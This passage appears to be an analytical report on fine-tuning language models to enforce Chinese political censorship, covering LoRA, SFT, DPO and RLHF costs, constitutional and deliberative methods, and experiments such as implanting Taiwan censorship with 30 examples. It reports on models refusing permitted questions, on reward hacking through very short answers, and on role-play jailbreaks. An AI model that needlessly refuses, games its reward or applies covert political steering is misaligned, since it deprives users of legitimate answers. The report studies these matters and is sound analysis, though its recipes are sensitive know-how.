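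Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small correction to them. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), and the model then uses:

W′ = W + BA

The number r, called the rank, is small. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Only the weights in B and A need the extra storage, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes plus some working memory, and a developer can train it on one good consumer graphics card. LoRA saves less computing time than memory, because training still runs every example through the whole model.

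After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets the censorship. The developer can instead keep the adapter as a separate file, typically tens of megabytes. A company could in principle load it only for users in mainland China and run the unmodified model elsewhere.

LoRA came from research on making training more efficient, not on alignment, and general-purpose fine-tuning tools have long supported both LoRA and SFT.

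### Thirty answers about Taiwan

The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 inherited almost none of its censorship. Naseh and colleagues tested how much effort it would take to pass it on deliberately. They took a public set of 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning and added up to 30 questions about Taiwan with R1's censored answers, which have no reasoning and repeat the official position. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on each version of the set, using SFT for five epochs on four A100 processors.

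The researchers had set aside another 200 Taiwan questions for testing, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was censored. With 30 added examples, the model gave censored answers to 191 of the 200 questions (95.5%), although those examples made up less than 3% of the training set.

They also compared three ways of choosing ten examples:

| Ten added examples | Censored answers to 200 new questions |
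|---|---|
| R1's stock answers, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| R1's stock answers, one from each of ten subtopics | 84.5% |
| The same refusal for all ten questions | 98.5% |

Choosing varied questions made almost no difference. The five-answer gap between the first two rows could easily be chance. Using one fixed refusal made a large difference, probably because a single sentence is easier to memorize. Over five epochs, the model saw that sentence 50 times, whereas R1's stock answers vary in wording and content.

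The researchers then checked whether the censored examples had made the model worse at other work. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and the other two tests are mathematics:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 reasoning examples only | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| plus 1 censored | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
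| plus 2 | 20.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| plus 5 | 23.0% | 46.0% | 82.2% |
| plus 10 | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| plus 20 | 16.7% | 43.0% | 82.8% |
| plus 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

Naseh and colleagues conclude that performance was largely unaffected. That seems fair, although all six models trained with censored examples scored 1.8 to 4.6 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained without them. But the loss didn't grow as the researchers added more examples, and none of the six did worse on GPQA. AIME has only 30 problems, so most of the differences there amount to one or two answers.

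Adding more Taiwan examples also raised the censorship rate on 200 questions about ten other sensitive subjects, none of which appeared in the added examples. A censor would probably welcome that, but would be less pleased that the models increasingly skipped their reasoning in biology, chemistry and physics. They had learned this from R1's censored answers, in which the reasoning was empty. An answer without reasoning isn't necessarily wrong, but users choose a reasoning model because it works through hard problems.

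### Would this work for a real chatbot?

The starting model may have made the job easier. Qwen is a Chinese model, and Haselhorst and colleagues found that its later training had changed how it processes sensitive questions about China. They found a fainter sign of this in an early DeepSeek model. *Adversarial Alignment* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models' answers matched China's mainstream values on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is full agreement. On sovereignty questions asked in Chinese, the same Qwen model scored 4.68 before any extra training. It scored only 3.31 in English, the language used in the Taiwan experiment. So the model probably leaned towards the official position, but not strongly in English.

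Experiments with American models also suggest that Qwen isn't a special case. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six subjects in American politics. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers from one side. Both models moved towards that side, often on subjects they had not been trained on. For example, right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 lean strongly right on science.

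As few as 100 examples shifted a model's views across subjects, even when they made up only 2% of the training data. The same share overrode the fictional shipping charter in Baines and colleagues' experiment. GPT-3.5 also shifted more than the smaller Llama, and Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to shift. The Taiwan experiment's success is therefore probably not due to its model's small size.

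Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of training on newer Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a single 48-gigabyte processor. The shift again spread to other subjects. They then identified the small part of each network that affected political stance in general and froze it during training. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the average unwanted shift from 0.63 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 (most left-wing) to 1 (most right-wing). This research method goes beyond plain SFT and could help a censor who wants to change one subject without disturbing others. But reducing the unwanted shift by a third is a modest gain, and a censor may prefer some of the spillover anyway.

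None of these American experiments tested censorship itself. A model that leans further to the right doesn't necessarily keep to an approved answer 95% of the time.

The biggest weakness of the Taiwan experiment is its test questions. All 200 came from the same pool as the training examples, a collection of questions that R1 had censored. None was a harmless question about Taiwan, such as one about its night markets or chip industry. A model that refused every question containing the word "Taiwan" would have scored 100%, so the 98.5% result with a fixed refusal may partly reflect such a crude rule. A chatbot with a similar rule for every sensitive subject would probably exceed the national standard's limit on over-refusal.

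A developer would need to add harmless questions about Taiwan with normal answers, so that the model learns to tell them apart from sensitive ones. The experiment doesn't show how many would be needed. It also covers only one of the 96 sensitive topics on the researchers' list. Thirty examples for each topic would come to 2,880, although spillover between topics might reduce the number. The researchers also didn't test whether the censorship survives a long conversation or a user who keeps rephrasing the question.

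### Official answers by the hundred thousand

Gao and colleagues, who work at Minzu University of China, used far more data. They began with a Chinese version of Llama 3 that has 8 billion parameters. First they continued its pretraining on 33.7 gigabytes of news, government websites, policy documents and textbooks. Then they fine-tuned it on 940,168 examples:

| Source of the examples | Number |
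|---|---|
| Questions and answers generated from important documents | 604,963 |
| The Xuexi Qiangguo app | 212,040 |
| Foreign Ministry press conferences | 22,648 |
| General instruction data | 100,517 |

Foreign Ministry press conferences needed almost no preparation because they already consist of journalists' questions and a spokesperson's answers. For other official texts, a small language model wrote questions and took the answers from the text.

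In the last stage, one model wrote provocative questions about subjects such as Taiwan, a larger Qwen model answered them from the Chinese government's standpoint, and a third model discarded evasive or incomplete answers. This produced 64,238 more question-answer pairs in Chinese and English. The researchers used rank-8 LoRA throughout.

They tested the results on 174 questions about sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity, using the scale described above. An answer that avoided the question scored zero.

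| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based model after the first two stages | 3.72 | 2.06 |
| Llama-based model after all three | 4.80 | 4.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untuned | 4.21 | 3.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after the last stage only | 4.86 | 4.87 |

The amount of official text mattered much less than its form. After training on nearly a million examples, the Llama-based model still scored well below neutral in English. The last stage had 7% as many examples as the previous one but raised the English score by 2.5 points. Qwen did slightly better with that stage alone than the Llama-based model did with all three. The provocative questions probably helped because they resembled those in the test, and half of the test was in English.

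These scores are less reliable than they look, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model that the researchers tuned in the last row, and a larger Qwen wrote the training answers. The judge's scores exactly matched those of human annotators in about 87% of the cases the researchers compared. Gao and colleagues also leave preserving the model's other abilities to future work. One sign that those abilities may have suffered is that their model kept to the Chinese position on the 1969 border battle at Zhenbao Island but got the time and place wrong.

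### China Unicom's safety tuning

The closest evidence to company practice comes from China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms operator. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained R1 and the six models DeepSeek had distilled from it, using SFT alone. They trained on about 50,000 examples, some on safety and some of step-by-step reasoning to protect the models' abilities, and adjusted every weight instead of using LoRA. They released the retrained models for anyone to download. The largest is called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a name Huawei also uses for a different model.

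Their test, CHiSafetyBench, has 31 categories of risk, the same number as the national standard. One part has multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content. The other has risky questions that the model should refuse, ideally with some positive guidance. The heading "violation of values" covers violence and pornography as well as political offences, so scores under it are only a rough measure of political censorship.

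The largest improvements under that heading among the distilled models were:

| Measure, on questions about violations of values | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the question | 70 billion parameters | 81% | about 90% |
| Responds responsibly | 14 billion | 73% | about 91% |
| Gives a harmful answer | 7 billion | 3.4% | about 1.3% |

Other models improved less. In the multiple-choice part, accuracy on violations of values rose by between 0.25 and 28 points, with the largest gain in the full R1. R1 gained 72 points on inciting separatism, which is surprising because it already repeated the official line on Taiwan. This may be because R1 had been giving stock replies instead of choosing an option, which would count as wrong.

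Across all seven models and every kind of risk, the average refusal rate rose from 60.5% to 68.9%. (The paper's summary gives a gain of 18.39 points, but its table shows 8.39.) Even the 70-billion-parameter model, which had the largest gain on values, was still below the 95% suggested in the national standard for questions a chatbot should refuse. So 50,000 examples don't guarantee near-perfect refusal across a broad test, even though ten were enough for a narrow one. The model might still have passed the standard's test, since the questions are different.

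The damage to other abilities was small. Scores on a coding test fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The distilled models' mathematics results ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1, and changes in science scores ranged from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 5. The evaluation did not include harmless questions about sensitive subjects, so, like the Taiwan experiment, it can't show whether the models began to refuse too many questions.

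### What it costs

Individuals could already afford political fine-tuning in early 2023. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) describes how Rozado turned an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family into "RightWingGPT", which consistently gave conservative answers. He started with 354 short answers to political test questions and 224 longer ones, partly inspired by writers such as Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton, then enlarged the set by having another model rephrase the questions. A New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems* put the final number at about 5,000. Computing for the whole project, including trial runs and testing, cost less than $300.

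The model leaned right even on political tests that Rozado had not used in training. Rozado later showed in *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024) that modest amounts of data could move models to chosen positions on the political spectrum. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), Wachter, Radloff and colleagues also used SFT to make conservative and liberal versions of the same model. They note that earlier studies had done this with full fine-tuning and with cheaper methods that train only a few parameters.

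To estimate the computing cost of the Taiwan experiment, suppose the 1,030 examples average 5,000 tokens, since reasoning examples are long. Suppose also that an A100 processor performs 100 trillion operations per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 1,030 examples × 5,000 tokens × 5 epochs | about 26 million |
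| Operations | 6 × 7 billion parameters × 26 million tokens | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Processor time | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁴ per second | about 3 hours |
| Cost | 3 hours × $2 | about $6 |

Four processors would finish in about 45 minutes. If the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the run would still cost only $60. Almost all of the cost comes from the reasoning examples, and the 30 censored examples add less than a cent if each is 200 tokens long. On the same assumptions, training for three epochs on the 64,238 pairs in Gao and colleagues' last stage would cost about $22 if each pair is 500 tokens long.

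*Laboratory-Scale AI* (2024) gives a rough idea of the cost. It found that fine-tuning and running a small open model cost about as much as running GPT-4-Turbo on the same test questions, which came to $2.65 in one case.

Labor costs more than computing. If an employee on $40 an hour needs half an hour to write and check each answer, 30 answers cost $600, and 2,880 cost nearly $58,000. A developer can avoid most of this expense by copying answers from a model that already gives them, as Naseh and colleagues did with R1.

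Very large models take much more hardware to fine-tune. Full fine-tuning of R1's 671 billion parameters, at 16 bytes each, takes nearly 11 terabytes of memory, or at least 135 processors with 80 gigabytes each. With LoRA, the frozen weights alone would still fill 17 of these processors. Ball and Hackemann's rating of "moderate to high" computing power is about right for a model of that size but far too high for a small one.

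Low costs also help people who want to undo the censorship. The American company Perplexity AI retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts, and Naseh and colleagues found that the new version censored none of their 10,030 questions.

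## What does preference optimization add?

SFT gives a model answers to copy, and preference optimization adds answers to avoid. Some versions also grade answers the model writes itself. In the closest political comparison, preference optimization kept models to one side's opinions somewhat better than SFT did on the same data. It reduced needless refusals in some experiments and produced a great many in others, depending largely on which answers the developer chose to compare.

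### Reward models and the penalty for drifting

RLHF has two steps. The developer first trains the reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same question. A censor's staff might be shown an official account of Taiwan's status (A) and an answer calling Taiwan an independent country (F), and would choose A. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the training program minimizes:

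Loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(F))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and F at 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives an 82% chance that a person would choose A, and the loss is 0.20.

In the second step, the chatbot answers thousands of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake, this tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, such as the same patriotic sentence in reply to everything. The program therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a paper on needless refusals, gives the usual goal, which is to maximize:

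average reward − β × KL(P ‖ P₀)

P is the model in training and P₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL term measures how far apart their answer probabilities are, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Suppose β is 0.1 and one answer scores 3.0, but its log-probability is 20 higher under P than under P₀. The penalty is 2.0, leaving 1.0. If a second answer scores 2.5 and its log-probability is only 3 higher, the penalty is 0.3, leaving 2.2, so training favours the second answer.

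This second step doesn't require anyone to write approved answers. A censor could score answers with an output filter instead of a model of human choices, if the filter recognizes political content well enough.

### One DPO update, worked through

DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. For a question x, the loss is:

Loss = −log σ(β log [P(A | x) / P₀(A | x)] − β log [P(F | x) / P₀(F | x)])

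The first term grows as the approved answer becomes more likely than it was before training, and the second grows as the forbidden answer does. Training widens the gap between the two terms.

Suppose a toy model can give only three answers to a question about Taiwan. It gives the approved answer 20% of the time, the forbidden answer 50% and a third answer 30%. At the start, P equals P₀, so both terms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693.

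The model produces its probabilities from a raw score for each answer. With β at 0.1, the slope of the loss is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, upwards for the approved answer's score and downwards for the forbidden one's. A step size of 20 (far larger than real training would use) raises the first score by 1 and lowers the second by 1. That multiplies the approved answer's share by e, about 2.72, and divides the forbidden answer's share by the same number. Rescaling the three shares to add up to 100% gives the middle column:

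| Answer | Before | After one DPO update | After an SFT update of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 20% | 52.9% | 53.4% |
| Forbidden | 50% | 17.9% | 26.3% |
| Third answer | 30% | 29.2% | 20.3% |

The DPO loss is now 0.598. The slope has also shrunk slightly, because training adjusts the model less on pairs it already ranks correctly.

SFT raises the approved answer to about the same probability as DPO does, but lowers the probability of both other answers. The forbidden answer loses more only because it was more likely to begin with, since SFT has no information about which answer is forbidden. With DPO, nearly all of the increase comes from the forbidden answer, which is useful if the third answer is harmless and the censor wants to keep it.

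DPO can make an answer more likely even if it is not in any training pair, which is a weakness if that answer is also forbidden. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), which compares SFT and DPO for programming tasks, has an example with three answers. SFT is finished only when the preferred answer has a probability of 100%, but DPO can reach a loss of zero with the preferred answer at 20%, the rejected one at 0% and the unlisted one at 80%. A censor who used DPO alone could therefore train a model to stop giving one forbidden account of the Tiananmen massacre, only for it to give another. Developers usually run SFT first, which makes the approved answer likely before DPO starts. This is less of a problem with reinforcement learning, because the reward model also scores answers that are not in any pair.

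Preference pairs can also rank responses, which SFT examples can't do. For a sensitive question, a developer might rank the official account above a refusal, and a refusal above a forbidden statement. For a permitted question on the same subject, a full answer would rank above a refusal. SFT can include the full answer, but it can't mark the refusal as a mistake.

### The nearest political test

Researchers already use DPO to give models political opinions. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) describes moving models left or right with 20,000 examples per side, made from party manifestos. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates coalition talks between parties, used SFT and then DPO to make a model argue as a party would. It added DPO on the grounds that SFT gives the model a party's style but doesn't remove its tendency toward encyclopedic neutrality. DPO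 can train against that tendency by using neutral answers as the rejected examples. A censor would face the same problem with a model that tends to present several views of Taiwan.

That is an argument for DPO, not a measurement. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and DPO directly in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They took questions from American opinion surveys and trained four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to match the most common answers of 13 groups, such as Democrats, Republicans or people on low incomes. Each training pair contained a preferred reply, which argued for the group's most common answer, and a reply that argued for a different answer. SFT used only the preferred replies, and DPO used both. The two methods otherwise had the same data, including 28,170 pairs for each political party, and matched settings.

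The researchers then looked at new questions on which the groups disagreed:

| Training | Model favours its own group's answer | Model favours another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| A one-line description of the group in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

SFT also made the models slightly more likely to favour the other group's answer, while DPO made them less likely to. This fits the toy example. DPO also improved the models more than SFT did in 83% of the 52 combinations of model and group, and changed their general manner less. SFT made all 52 trained models hedge less, by more than a point on a five-point scale.

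The advantage is real but small, and the scoring may favor DPO. Zhao and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to prepared replies rather than grading answers the models wrote, and DPO trains models to rank one reply above another. They also trained each version only once. The test involved no state rules or refusals, so it is evidence about narrative steering at most.

### Does it reduce needless refusals?

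SFT leaves little room for improvement on plain harmful questions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites an earlier result that training data with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Any advantage of preference training should therefore show up mainly as less over-refusal and greater robustness to rewording.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tested the first of these in Hausa, a West African language. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on either 3,000 hand-corrected examples or those plus 7,000 machine translations, then applied DPO to each version. They tested every version on 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, with Google's Gemini as the judge. The quality scores run from 0 to 1:

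| Training | Needless refusals | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

DPO cut needless refusals sharply, and Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when. But DPO may have just undone what SFT taught, since it returned the model almost exactly to where it was before any training on every measure in the table. All five versions counted as refusing 100% of the harmful prompts, including the untuned one, which mostly failed to write coherent Hausa. Even the 11% rate of needless refusals is more than twice China's suggested limit for refusals of permitted questions, and the harmless prompts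 were not chosen to resemble forbidden ones.

Other experiments had the opposite result. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with DPO for safety had an over-refusal rate of 69%, which further fine-tuning on harmless data cut to 32%. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the results depended heavily on the choice of pairs. With pairs picked by a standard sampling method, DPO produced safe answers 100% of the time, but the model handled only 52% of the over-refusal questions correctly. More carefully built pairs raised safe answers from 96% to 97% on one test and from 86% to 94% on another, with a better balance between safety and usefulness. More pairs don't necessarily help, since in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, 5,406 filtered pairs worked better on a Llama model than the larger set they came from.

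Preference training for general quality can also weaken existing refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took models that had learned to refuse harmful requests through SFT, then applied DPO using ordinary users' preferences between chatbots. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points on average, and by 6.8 points in models that had seen safety-related text near the end of pretraining. Users tend to prefer answers to refusals, so a Chinese company that used this training to make its chatbot more pleasant would probably lose some political refusals too. It could counter this by adding political preference pairs to the data or doing the political training last.

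### Does it hold up better when users reword a question?

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from the same starting point, with the same prompts and similar amounts of computing. A light round of SFT on about 3,600 examples from DeepSeek-R1 first taught the model, a Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, to reason about harmful requests. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

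The training used 2,000 prompts. For harmful prompts, the reward was a moderation service's score of how safe the answer was. For harmless and ambiguous prompts, it was a reward model's score of how well the answer did the task. The test used 400 harmful requests under four kinds of attack, two of which reword the request in ordinary language, along with harmless questions that sound dangerous. Reinforcement learning gave the best trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. On models with about 8 billion parameters, it also did better than circuit breaking, the research method that scrambles a model's processing of a subject.

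The mix of prompts was essential. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the model quickly earned the maximum reward with very short answers and began refusing harmless questions. A censor who rewarded a chatbot only for avoiding forbidden statements would risk the same result. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final outcome isn't enough for one model to learn both goals. In the open models it examined, the written reasoning often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a decision to refuse or comply.

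Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, also favour reinforcement learning, because the results of SFT varied so much with the model and the data. One set of safety examples, taken from DeepSeek-R1, raised the safety score of a model distilled from R1 by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score of IBM's Granite model, which started higher, by only 0.02. Two other sets had little effect on the distilled model or made it worse. Reinforcement learning with the first set improved both safety and mathematics on the distilled model. A censor who trains a model on approved answers from another company's chatbot may therefore get much weaker results if the two models are unrelated.

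Good SFT data can nevertheless go a long way. The model card for *RealSafe-R1-7B*, an R1-distilled model that Jia and colleagues list among the SFT-based methods, reports refusals of harmful questions before and after its safety training:

| Form of the question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.1% | 99.8% |
| Reworded to persuade | 37.2% | 98.0% |
| Reworded repeatedly by another model | 30.4% | 89.9% |

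Such figures don't measure how many harmless questions the model also began to refuse, but they are evidence against the idea that robustness to rewording requires reinforcement learning. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* also suggests that the training data matters. Training on safe answers copied directly from R1 barely improved safety, while removing five risky patterns from the copied reasoning helped substantially. Short or template reasoning then worked about as well as long reasoning.

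These refusal experiments all concern general harms, such as crime and violence, rather than a government's political rules. The broad lesson about training data probably carries over to political rules, because the formulas are the same for any subject and Frank found similar internal mechanisms behind political and safety refusals, but the specific numbers probably don't. A permitted and a forbidden question about the Communist Party's history may differ by only a few words, so over-refusal could be a harder problem. Most of these tests also count refusals or safe answers, so they don't measure narrative steering. Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable judge. Moderation services that recognize violence are easy to find, but judging political answers requires knowing the current official position on each subject.

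### Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe

The best-known Chinese model trained for compliance in this way is DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei and Zhejiang University announced in September 2025. It shares its name with a separate China Unicom model, and DeepSeek apparently had no part in it. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Huawei adapted R1 using 1,000 of its Ascend AI chips. Huawei said the new model was "nearly 100 percent successful" against common problems, including politically sensitive content, toxic speech and incitement to illegal acts, but 40% successful when users disguised their requests with role-play, invented scenarios or encoded text. The overall figure was 83%, which Huawei put 8% to 15% above R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-235B.

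Huawei also reported that the model's abilities fell by less than 1%. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) adds that the plain test covered 14 kinds of threat and that the ability tests included general knowledge and mathematical reasoning.

The "nearly 100%" covers more than political questions, so the success rate on those alone could be somewhat different. The overall figure also depends on the mix of plain and disguised questions. If it is a simple average across all questions, about 72% of them must have been plain. Equal numbers of each would have given an overall figure of about 70%.

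The 40% is poor for a chatbot that relies on its weights alone. With DeepSeek's external filter, only about 4% of R1's answers to adversarial questions were unsafe, although that was on a different test. Huawei's published figures don't include R1's own score on the disguised questions, so the 40% could be a large improvement or almost none.

*DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, Zhejiang University and Huawei's introduction to the project, describes how the team trained the model. They wrote safety examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values", each with a safe answer and reasoning that led to it. They used these for supervised training, applied reinforcement learning "by RLHF and other methods", and then tested safety and general ability. The document doesn't name the other methods or describe the reward.

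It also has no ablation, a test that removes one stage at a time to measure what each contributes. The closest comparison is China Unicom's model, which also started from R1 but used only SFT. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised the full R1's refusal rate on risky questions by 13.4 points. Huawei's model outperformed R1 by between 8% and 15% overall. The two tests are too different to show which model is better, but these figures give no reason to think that reinforcement learning made a dramatic difference.

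### What other Chinese developers report

Gao and colleagues' 2026 model is among the most closely trained on official positions. They describe only further pretraining and fine-tuning, with no reward model or preference pairs. Their pipeline already filtered out evasive and incomplete answers, so it could easily have produced pairs for DPO by using those answers as the worse half of each pair.

They did use alignment data to train a model to write provocative questions. They fine-tuned it on the misaligned responses in the Safe RLHF dataset, which other researchers had published for safety training. So published alignment research made this political training easier, even though the method was ordinary SFT.

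The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory relied much more on reinforcement learning for *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a model that reasons about text and images. Several verifiers guided the training by checking the model's answers against different principles. The laboratory contrasts this with RLHF, which it describes as simply learning human preferences. The project's stated aim is safety in general, so it is weak evidence about political compliance.

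Preference data in Chinese used to be scarce. *COIG-P* (2025) describes a Chinese reward model and a set of 1,006,000 Chinese preference samples built with the help of language models. Training on the samples improved several Qwen models by 2% to 12% on a general test. A company could use such a set to improve its chatbot's everyday answers and add its own preference pairs on political topics, which would cost far less than building all the data itself.

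DeepSeek's own assessment suggests that the filter matters more than the training. The report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's inherent safety as "moderate", about equal to a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and rates it as superior only when the external risk control system is added. It also warns that further fine-tuning of a public model can weaken its built-in protections.

### Which parts are still frontier techniques?

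Generic tools already support DPO and GRPO, and published work uses such tools in a routine way. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* based its DPO settings on Hugging Face's documentation. *Digital Pantheon* used Apple's MLX software to train a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

Reinforcement learning on a small model is cheap too. Kim and colleagues trained each model on four A6000 processors in 5 to 10 hours, which would cost $40 to $80 per model at $2 per processor-hour. A model of R1's size needs far more hardware, as Huawei's 1,000 chips suggest, but the algorithm can be the same.

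It is still difficult to choose preference pairs and rewards that make a model avoid forbidden answers without refusing permitted ones. A company can try to do this by trial and error, using its own bank of questions to refuse and questions to answer. Alignment research could shorten the search, and the papers on over-refusal address almost exactly the problem that China's two refusal tests create.

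Some newer methods are more clearly frontier techniques. *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* finds that simply rewarding safe reasoning works poorly, because the model's attempts are too similar to give a useful signal. Its method finds the step where the model starts to comply with a harmful request, replaces it with one that raises a safety concern, and trains the model on the original and the replacement as a pair. A censor could do the same at the point where a model begins to recall what happened in 1989. R1's blank reasoning on censored questions has a similar effect, but anyone who runs the weights can easily bypass it.

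## What do methods based on written principles add?

Preference training needs someone to judge which of two answers is better. Methods based on written principles give a model a list of rules and have it judge instead. That could save a censor a lot of labelling, and researchers and companies in China already build filters in a similar way. There is far less evidence that anyone has trained a chatbot's own political behaviour this way.

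### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the idea at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their procedure had five steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that tries to draw out something harmful. Asked how to hack a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The same model criticizes its answer by a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrites the answer. It does this four times for each prompt.
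3. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model chooses the one that better fits a principle.
5. The developer trains a reward model on those choices and continues as in RLHF.

The method saves labour in step 4. Bai and colleagues still used 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, but a model made all 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness. At one minute each, those would have taken people about 3,000 hours.

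Crowdworkers judged the new model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human judgements of harm. The comparison was a little unfair to the older models, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply, whereas the human judgements used to train those models had often rewarded evasion. Still, the new model almost never evaded a question, which would help a company that has to keep its refusals of permitted questions below 5%.

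A censor could replace the principles with questions such as "Which answer better protects national unity?" The judging model would need to have learned the official position, but many Chinese models have, including the untuned Qwen model in Gao and colleagues' test.

The details of the method seem to matter little. Large models did about as well when asked to rewrite their answers without criticizing them first, and using more principles did not improve harmlessness scores. But models trained too much began replying to most hostile prompts by telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A model overtrained on political principles might similarly add a patriotic slogan to every answer.

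Constitutions have since become much longer. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes how to generate training text from the 2026 constitution for Claude, which has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens. When a model writes or rewrites a response, the software puts only the relevant section in the model's prompt. A government's content rules, with all their exceptions, would fit easily into a document of that size.

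Methods based on written principles may save less labour in China than they appear to, because the national standard still requires a human auditor to approve every safety label.

### Training a model to reason over a policy

In Constitutional AI, the chatbot learns from answers and scores rather than from the text of the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the chatbot the text of the rules.

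The developer puts the relevant policy in a model's system prompt and has the model reason about it before answering a risky question. Another model, also given the policy, filters out poor attempts. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the chatbot on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a model with access to the policy scores the chatbot's answers. Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand. OpenAI found that its o1 model, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless questions.

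Outsiders soon reproduced the recipe on a small scale. *STAR-1* (2025) used about 1,000 examples and policies for eight kinds of harm, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes training weaker models on a stronger model's reasoning with plain supervised fine-tuning. A developer could replace the safety policies with a political rulebook without needing a new algorithm.

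The method can expose a censor's rules, because reasoning models often show users their reasoning. A chatbot might, for example, write out its rule on the 1989 protests before declining to discuss them. A developer could hide the reasoning on its own website, but not from people who download the weights and run the model themselves. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on censored questions is blank, so it probably did not learn its political answers this way.

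### Classifiers made from written rules

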